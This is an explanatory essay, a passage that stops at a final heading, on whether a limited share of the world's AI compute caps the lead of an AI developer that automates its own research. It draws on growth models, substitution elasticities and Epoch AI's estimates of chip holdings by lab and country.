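# Does a limited share of the world's compute cap the lead of an AI developer that automates its own research?

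## Why compute might limit a lab that automates its research

In the AI industry, compute means the total processing power of the specialized chips a developer can use. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind need it to build their models, run them for customers and test ideas for the next model. Until recently, people did nearly all the thinking in that research. Models now do a growing part of it, and if one developer's models came to do all of it, that developer might improve its systems too fast for any rival to keep up. Sceptics answer that thinking alone does not make a better model, because ideas have to be tested on chips, and rivals buy chips too.

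### How AI research works

Much of AI research is a repeated cycle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers design a possible improvement, write tests of model performance, build the software to try the idea at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behavior, and put the ideas that work into a core training run. In a training run, chips adjust a model's internal numbers, over a vast body of data, until the model performs well. For the largest models, this can occupy big data centers for months, so researchers try ideas on small models first and extrapolate. The extrapolation is sometimes very accurate. OpenAI predicted certain properties of its GPT-4 model from runs with less than a thousandth of the compute, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced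 AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress as incremental, with engineers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

Cognitive labor is the thinking in this loop, whether people or models do it. An automated researcher is an AI system that does the work of a human AI researcher, and today's systems do part of that work. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, though Anthropic reports that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. At OpenAI, agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Fully automated researchers would also choose the problems, but they would still need to run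 experiments, and thinking a hundred times faster would not make the same test finish sooner on the same chips.

### The argument for a runaway lead

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an intelligence explosion would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the modern version the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which find better algorithms.

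The number of researchers matters as well as their quality. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. In 2025 Forethought estimated that a developer could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier model, each producing about ten words a second, and expected many millions within a few years. But if a model needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

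Forethought also gives a toy model of the loop on a fixed stock of chips. The chips can run one automated researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the compute that a researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each halving takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first halving takes two months, the second takes one and a half, the third takes a little over one, and the intervals keep shrinking. If each halving takes three times as many papers as the last, the intervals grow from two months to three to four and a half, and progress slows. Progress accelerates when each halving takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows when it takes more. Accelerating progress that comes from AI improving its own algorithms, with no added hardware, is called a software intelligence explosion.

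If one developer enters such a loop before the others, a small head start can grow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

### The reply

The toy model uses chips only to run AI researchers and leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Sceptics start from that omission. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out their case before arguing against it. The sceptics argue that machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. Cleverer researchers can waste less compute on bad experiments, but only up to a point, and each further gain takes more experiments than the last because the easy ideas go first. With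 a fixed supply of chips, progress therefore eventually slows, however many researchers there are.

The final training run and the automated researchers also need chips, and running automated researchers is already expensive. Udinmwen reports that the OpenAI researchers who use agents most run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

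AI developers themselves accept much of this argument. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor for progress" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Anthropic expects that once models build their own successors, the pace will depend entirely on the availability of compute, or on how quickly the models discover ways to use less of it. The second possibility is significant, and sceptics who argue that compute will limit such a lab need to rule it out.

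The last part of the reply is that the leader and its rivals buy chips in the same market. Nvidia makes a huge fraction of the world's AI chips, as Whitfill and Wu note, and sells to both. The leader's stock of chips is expected to grow, since the world's total grows about 3.3-fold a year, by an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The reply depends on the rivals' stocks growing along with the leader's. Economists' models of a software intelligence explosion usually hold the *amount* of compute fixed, but a cap on one developer's lead depends on its *share* of the world's compute.

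### The basic quantities

AI compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak low-precision arithmetic speed of one H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, so a chip three times as fast counts as three. A developer's compute share is the compute it can use divided by all the operational AI compute in the world. For example, a developer with 2 million H100-equivalents would have a 10 percent share if 20 million were operating worldwide.

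The developer can use those chips in three ways. It might use 600,000 to test ideas and do trial training runs (experiment compute), 300,000 for a model's final training run (training compute), and the remaining 1.1 million to run finished models (inference compute). Of those 1.1 million, 900,000 might serve customers and 200,000 might run automated researchers. If the developer then moved 200,000 chips from customers to research, it would double its automated staff while its compute share stayed at 10 percent, but it would give up the income from those customers.

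Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, whose text prediction could be matched by 2026 in 1/700 of the training time because of better algorithms. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the imaginary developer's methods need half as many chips as its rivals' methods, its 2 million chips are equivalent to 4 million of theirs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same multiplication to research staff, measuring effective compute in researcher-equivalents. If 200,000 chips each support two researcher-equivalents, the total is 400,000, and doubling efficiency raises it to 800,000. Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out the compute used for experiments and training, so its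 results cannot show that experiments won't slow progress.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the elasticity of research speed with respect to research compute is one half, so a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its research speed.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is a different quantity, and much of the dispute turns on it. It expresses how easily one input replaces another. Above 1, thinking and compute are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarce one limits output. Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula, which with equal weights on the two inputs reads

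R = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute, L is cognitive labor and R is the resulting research effort. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K times L.) Set all three to 1 today, hold compute there, and add thinking:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
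| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labor can replace compute. With compute held fixed, unlimited research labor would only double the research effort if σ is 0.5, while a hundredfold increase in labor would multiply it by thirty if σ is 2.

### Four claims inside the reply

The reply combines four claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

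1. Research cannot speed up much while a developer's compute stays fixed.
2. The leader cannot greatly raise its share of the world's compute.
3. The leader cannot use better algorithms to make do with far fewer chips than its rivals.
4. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others, requires a large share of compute.

Compute share caps the lead only if all four are at least roughly true. Suppose that research on fixed compute could run ten times as fast, and that the imaginary developer automates six months before anyone else. In those months it makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace while its rivals make half a year's worth, so its 10 percent share of compute has done very little to cap its lead. If automation can at most double the pace, the same head start yields one year of progress against half a year, a lead that rivals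 could plausibly close.

How much compute limits such a lab depends partly on what kind of experiment its researchers need. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu also consider the possibility that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative. Better algorithms would not let a developer run more of those, because the developer would also use the efficiency gains to make its largest runs more capable, and an experiment near that size would need as much compute as before.

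If research is as slow as the sceptics expect but the leader's share of the world's compute rises from 10 percent to 60 percent, the leader will have one and a half times the compute of everyone else combined. The dependence of research on chips then works in its favor. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call such effects "self-evidently already occurring" at the level of a single firm, but they assume that the firm's purchases do not affect prices much. This assumption is reasonable for a firm that buys a few percent of world supply, but doubtful for one that wants half of it.

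The leader might also stay at 10 percent of the world's chips and keep a tenfold advantage in algorithmic efficiency to itself. Its 2 million chips would then do the work of 20 million, against the 18 million that all its rivals hold. Having such an advantage is different from doing research quickly. A lab could quickly discover methods that help only on larger clusters than it has, and Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress so far has favored large scales. A lab whose research is slow could also find one method that nobody else discovers for years. How long such an advantage lasts depends on leaks and independent rediscovery, which growth models of a single developer leave out.

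Even if the sceptics are right on all of these points and the leader stays only a few months ahead, they could still be wrong about how much power that lead gives it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relatively small gaps in technical skill between firms could lead to large gaps in what their models can do in the world. If a lead of a few months is enough to dominate, limiting the lead to that length would not protect anyone.

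Smaller failures also add up. If the imaginary developer doubles its share to 20 percent and gains a threefold efficiency advantage, its 4 million chips count as 12 million. The rest of the world has 16 million, so the developer has about 43 percent of all effective compute. The larger share alone would have given it 20 percent, and the efficiency advantage alone 25 percent.

### What kinds of evidence bear on each claim

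Researchers use growth models to work out whether research would stall without more chips at a given σ, and they try to estimate σ from developers' past spending. The estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four firms, and their result changed from labor and compute being substitutes to being complements when they counted large experiments instead of raw compute. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, which would be expensive, or at least to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Labs' own records are also relevant, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on what share of research spending goes to running automated researchers.

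The evidence on whether a leader can raise its share of compute comes from markets, including counts of who uses which chips, prices and revenues, and contracts that reserve future supply. Comparisons between developers that reach similar capability with unequal compute help show whether a leader could make do with fewer chips, as do experiments that rerun known algorithms at several scales to see whether their gains hold at small scales. No one has yet observed an AI developer with a decisive strategic advantage, so the evidence on whether such a developer would need a large share of compute consists of strategic arguments, scenarios, and historical and security cases in which the side with fewer resources won.

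## Counts of who uses the world's AI compute

AI developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so outsiders have to estimate. The newest estimates cover only parts of the industry. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites near Memphis, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute. About 1.1 million of these were available to SpaceX's own AI lab, SpaceXAI, because SpaceX had rented the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic also gained around 200,000 at an Amazon site in Indiana in the first half of the year. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, puts SpaceXAI's coming total at nearly 1.44 million chips, not H100-equivalents. One of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

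The latest count of compute use that covers all the leading American labs is for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median for each lab and a range that has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure. The last column shows each median as a share of a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents, then of 12 million.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
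|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4–5% |

Google DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's, so either lab may have had the most compute. The amounts are also out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025.

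### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

The OpenAI figure is based on the company's data-center power capacity, which it disclosed was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. How much compute this capacity supports depends on the chips. Including its share of the servers and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the peak speed. So 1.9 gigawatts could power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, or 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, with a delay for installation. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the going rental prices, gives 1.64 million. The two methods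 use mostly different data, so their agreement makes the OpenAI figure fairly credible.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and a competitor's estimate may be biased. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less compute per watt than the others. Based on spending, the count would be lower. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much on cloud compute in 2025 as OpenAI did, and 42 percent of OpenAI's count is only 0.73 million H100-equivalents. But Anthropic's chips are probably cheaper, and much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. Two Amazon sites alone probably gave it 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs. A count of around a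 million or more therefore seems more likely than 0.73 million.

The calculation for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab starts from the chips their parent companies own. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief has said that around half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI assumes, with a good deal of guesswork, that DeepMind's models use about 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent of the total. Its guess for Meta, which it calls "vibe-sy", is that the lab gets about half of the compute and the systems that choose posts and advertisements get the rest.

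SpaceXAI is the easiest case because SpaceX has published chip counts for its data centers. The documentation gives a median of 635,000, slightly higher than the table's, but the difference is too small to matter here.

### The world total and OpenAI's share

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a world total by adding up deliveries by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's deliveries from its revenue and chip prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025. The total leaves out smaller chipmakers, which makes it too low, and includes chips that owners have retired, which makes it too high. Neither error is likely to be large.

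By the end of 2025 the five companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but some of those chips were still in transit or waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how many were operational from total sales a few months earlier. If chips take one quarter to come online, about 16 million were operational at the end of the year. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were, because sales were growing so fast. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 10.9 percent of the larger total and 14.5 percent of the smaller one, which is why its share is usually given as 10 to 15 percent.

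The true range is wider, from 8 percent (the low end of OpenAI's interval divided by 16 million) to 18 percent (the high end divided by 12 million). The installation lag is also poorly known. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in 2025 that installation took about three months and later that it took only weeks, though chips may also spend time with the firms that assemble servers. If nearly all of the 20 million chips were already running, OpenAI's share was closer to 9 percent.

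The five labs together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 to 51 percent of the operational total. The upper figure is probably too high, because a longer lag would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. Much of the remaining compute runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and models for images or biology. A leading lab could therefore gain a lot of compute without taking any from the other four.

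These counts have other limits. They use each chip's theoretical peak speed, but real performance varies with the task. They also include rented chips that are idle. OpenAI's figure leaves out the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might raise the figure by up to a quarter. The omission is reasonable for a question about research, since OpenAI could not have moved those chips to research.

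The table also does not show how much of each lab's compute went to research. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly used about half its compute for research and training and half to serve customers, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. The gap between them may therefore have been proportionally smaller in research compute than in total compute. The split is even less certain for the other three labs.

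### Owners and countries

Most of these chips belong to companies other than the labs that use them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All five except Meta rent chips to other companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their compute that way.

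Ownership affects how quickly a lab could expand. If Google gave DeepMind all of its running chips, DeepMind's compute would more than double, from about 1.6 million to 3.4 million H100-equivalents, and its share of the world's compute would reach roughly 20 percent. Google could do this without buying any chips, but it would have to cut off its cloud customers, including Anthropic, and shut down the AI systems behind its search and advertising. OpenAI has no such reserve, so it has to find another company willing to supply the chips, and some of the possible suppliers have their own AI labs.

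The newest estimate by country, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), finds that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate uses customs records and data on domestic production. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, but it covered only a dataset of large computing clusters, so the difference does not show that China's share fell.

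Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count of known sales. That count excludes smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the median estimate would raise the Chinese share by about 3 percentage points. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice Epoch AI says American export rules generally permit.

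China's share of the world's AI compute is about as large as OpenAI's was at the end of 2025. A Chinese developer that somehow obtained every chip in the country would have roughly a tenth of the world's compute. A single developer in the United States could gain much more compute within its own country.

### How far a share can grow

If a lab with a share s of the world's compute took over every other chip, its compute would grow by a factor of 1/s. OpenAI has 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute, so its compute could grow at most about 7 to 10 times.

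The formula assumes that the world's stock of compute is fixed. If the stock triples in a year, a lab's compute could in principle grow by a factor of 3/s over that year, though its share could still rise only by a factor of 1/s. Research compute can grow by a larger factor than total compute, because a lab can also move chips to research from other uses. A lab that starts with half of its chips on research and ends with every chip in the world on research multiplies its research compute by 2/s, which is 13 to 20 times for OpenAI.

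How much 7 to 10 times the compute would help a lab depends on how much it speeds up research. If the elasticity of research speed to compute is one half, as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, ten times the research compute would make research about three times as fast. The effect relative to rivals could be greater, because they would lose the chips that the leader gained. A lab whose share of the world's AI compute rose from 10 to 80 percent would go from one ninth as much compute as everyone else combined to four times as much.

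No lab could take every chip, but labs' shares have been growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if this continued. Suppose the top two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have 20 percent between them, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year, reaching 20% × (4/3)^t after t years. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent in the fifth year. The last column below is calculated from the same assumptions.

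| Year | The two labs' combined share at the end of the year | Part of that year's new chips they would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

By the fifth year the two labs would have to obtain nearly every new AI chip in the world, so the trend would probably break before then. Epoch AI calls the illustration naïve and expects the labs to slow down, come to dominate the industry, or both. Even at a combined 84 percent, two labs of equal size would have 42 percent each. A single lab that started at 10 percent and grew at the same rates would also have 42 percent after five years.

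More recent data suggest that the gap in growth rates has not closed. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If each company's compute had grown in line with its spending since the end of 2025, Anthropic's share of the world's compute would have risen from 7–10 percent to about 11–15 percent in a year, and OpenAI's from 11–15 percent to about 13–17 percent. These estimates are rough because rental prices rose in 2026, so each dollar may have bought less compute.

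All of these changes take years, whereas a lab that automates its research might be only months ahead of its rivals. At the rates in Epoch AI's illustration, a lab with 10 percent of the world's compute would have 11.5 percent after six months. To reach 20 percent in that time, it would need about a third of all the new chips that came online worldwide. To go from 15 to 30 percent, a lab would need half of them.

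## Growth models: does research stall when compute is fixed?

A lab with a lead of a few months has little time to raise its share of compute, so its gain from automating research depends mostly on how much faster the research can go on the chips it already has. Economists model this with two equations. The first gives the lab's research effort at a given moment, based on its compute and cognitive labor, and the second describes how that effort improves algorithms over time.

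### The two equations

In its general form, the formula for research effort that Whitfill and Wu use is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute and L is cognitive labor, as before, and γ is the weight on compute, which the earlier version set at one half. If compute and labor both start at 1, then γ is the percentage by which effort rises when a lab adds one percent more compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that for a lab that spends its money efficiently, such a percentage also equals the input's share of the research budget. Equal weights therefore describe a lab that spends as much on researchers as on research compute.

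Algorithms then improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is one half, four times the effort only doubles the pace. φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is 1, constant effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. When φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and the percentage shrinks each year. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

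A further assumption is that once AI can do everything a human researcher does, cognitive labor is the human staff plus the number of AI copies the lab can run, and that number rises in proportion to A. Whitfill and Wu hold the human staff and all compute fixed, so any acceleration has to come from A.

### When progress explodes

Whitfill and Wu derive different conditions for explosive growth at different values of σ. The last column below shows the case where λ is 1 and the weights are equal.

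| σ | Condition for an explosion | φ must be above |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.5 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce compute with more thinking. Research effort eventually grows in proportion to the number of AI copies, and so in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Progress explodes if the extra effort outweighs the rising difficulty of new ideas, which happens when the ratio r = λ/(1−φ) is above 1, the same threshold as in Forethought's toy model. Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Tadepalli lists published estimates of r with central values from 0.8 to 4, which fall on both sides of that threshold.

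When σ is exactly 1, doubling the number of AI copies less than doubles the effort, because effort also depends on compute, which is fixed and has weight γ. The return r then has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights and 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute about two thirds of the weight, which cuts the effective return by about two thirds, to below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also assumes that σ is 1, but its median effective return is higher, at 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6), after adjusting for limited compute and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. It puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 percent. Forecasters often assume this middle case, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates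 AI models, does in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, however many AI copies the lab runs. An explosion then requires φ to be above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But if φ were above 1, a fixed team of human researchers would set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Showing that σ is below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion on fixed chips, almost regardless of the other parameters.

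"Explosion" here means that A becomes infinite within a finite time, which few if any researchers expect literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the equations treat the feedback as continuous, whereas a lab has to finish an improvement before it can use it to make the next one. If each round takes at least some minimum time, efficiency cannot become infinite within a finite time, but it can still grow enormously. For example, if each round adds the square of the current efficiency, efficiency goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four rounds, which take a year at three months each. Ord's result therefore matters much less for whether a lab could get far ahead than it does for the mathematics.

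### How high the ceiling is

Most of the debate uses ρ instead of σ. The two are related by ρ = (σ−1)/σ, or σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a negative ρ means that compute and thinking are complements. The production function becomes

F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative and compute is fixed at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero as labor grows without limit, so effort approaches γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, for a ρ of −0.2, and 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, for a ρ of −0.4.

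| ρ | σ | Effort with 1,000 times the thinking | With unlimited thinking | With unlimited thinking, if compute has two thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks treats the weight as less important than ρ and sets it at one half throughout. The last column suggests that the weight deserves more attention, since at a ρ of −0.2, using Ho and Whitfill's weight instead lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8.

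Research can speed up for months even when fixed compute puts a ceiling on effort. Suppose that a lab suddenly gets unlimited automated researchers, that r is 1.2 and λ is 1, and that efficiency had been tripling every year. With a ρ of −0.4, progress jumps to 5.7 times its old pace, then slows as ideas get harder. It returns to the old pace after about 11 months. By then efficiency has risen eightfold, which would have taken about 23 months without automation, so the lab has gained about a year. With a ρ of −0.2, progress stays above the old pace for 13 months and efficiency rises 64-fold. That would otherwise have taken nearly four years, so the lab gains nearly three. No real lab would have unlimited researchers, so the gains would be smaller.

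### Epoch AI's case that compute ends an explosion early

Epoch AI once estimated that an explosion would be about as likely as not if thinking were the only input to software research. Its *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warned that this kind of model overstates the chance of an explosion if experiments matter. The later *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes that warning its main argument.

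Among the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not show they are a complement to thinking. Researchers have also been automating their programming for decades, first with software libraries and recently with language models, but science has not sped up dramatically.

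Epoch AI takes its value for σ from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US factories was 0.7, which is a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argues that this would be enough to end an explosion before algorithms had become ten times as efficient.

Epoch AI does not show the calculation, but the equations above give a similar result. With equal weights, one percent more labor raises effort by half a percent when AI first replaces the staff. This figure falls as labor grows and the stock of chips stays fixed, and progress accelerates only while the figure is above 1/r percent. If ρ is −0.4 and r is 3, acceleration ends once efficiency has risen 5.7-fold. If r is below 2, acceleration never starts. It lasts beyond a tenfold gain only near the top of the published range, and with an r of 4 it ends at 16-fold. Epoch AI's claim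 is therefore sound for most published values of r, provided that an estimate from factories applies to AI labs.

Epoch AI acknowledged this large proviso. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, called its own evidence low-quality, and could not rule out that σ is 1 or more. It concluded only that an explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's answer, agrees that the argument would be devastating if the borrowed numbers applied. The economic estimates he has heard of put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100. He gives many reasons to think ρ is closer to zero in AI research.

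He calls the extrapolation from factories "truly heroic". The studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. This is an equally good reason to distrust −0.4 and −0.1, because the ceiling depends entirely on what happens when the ratio is very high.

Davidson adds that estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ nearer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around plentiful labor, and that fast-thinking AI might reorganize a lab in days or weeks. But this lab would have to keep the same chips, whereas a factory can replace its machines when it reorganizes. He also mentions an extreme case, which he grants is not feasible, in which AI researchers do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so that thinking fully replaces compute. This would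 not help a lab with fixed chips, because its AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more compute to do the arithmetic in their heads than to run the experiment.

His point about quality is stronger. Factory estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but an intelligence explosion would also produce smarter and faster ones. Eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median guess was six times. A ρ of −0.4 implies a maximum speedup of 5.7 times even with unlimited labor, so the guess and the borrowed value of ρ are unlikely to both be right. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a large effect is plausible because a better researcher learns more from each experiment. That is a bit like having more compute, which raises the maximum speedup. His point about speed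 is less persuasive, because faster thinking does not make experiments finish sooner.

Davidson also argues that the ceilings are too low. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because a lab with abundant cognitive labor could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failures early and optimize all its software. Forethought's later paper reports a survey of five researchers that can be used to check his judgment. They considered a lab that replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the labor. With equal weights on labor and compute, the production function predicts a speed-up of about 5 if ρ is −0.4, 10 if it is −0.2, and 30 if it is zero.

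The researchers' guesses for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5, which Forethought converts into a tenfold speed-up of software progress. This matches a ρ of −0.2 almost exactly. But when the researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a factor of 28, which is close to a ρ of zero. The same five people's answers therefore imply either a ceiling of about 32 or no ceiling, depending on how they were asked. Most of these estimates count against a ρ of −0.4, though the lowest guess does not. The guesses are also an imperfect guide to ρ, because someone who expects a lot of duplicated work would give a low number even if compute were plentiful.

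Davidson's highest-ranked reply is that there are several routes to better AI, and only one of them has to avoid compute-heavy experiments. Labs might extrapolate from small tests, build better software around finished models, or use models to produce training data for their successors. But a route that needs little compute may not go very far. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half of the compute and AI reduces one of them a thousandfold, the total still falls by only about half. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that runs at 50 percent of its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. A lab could make several bursts of progress in these ways without the long acceleration that an explosion requires.

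Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages. He suggests that the exact value within this range matters little until labor has grown more than a thousandfold. In the table above, however, the speed-up at a thousandfold is already 10 in one case and 32 in the other.

Davidson puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40 percent, and calls the numbers very tentative. He defines an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. If efficiency now triples every year, that is more than ten years of progress. In the earlier example with unlimited researchers, a ρ of −0.2 and an r of 1.2, efficiency rises only about 60-fold in the first year. With an r of 3, it rises about 2,000-fold.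 Davidson's probability therefore depends heavily on ρ being much closer to zero than −0.2, or on some route to an explosion that the formula does not cover. Forethought's later model, which has no ceiling because it sets σ at 1, gives about a 60 percent chance of a thousandfold gain within a year.

### When better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

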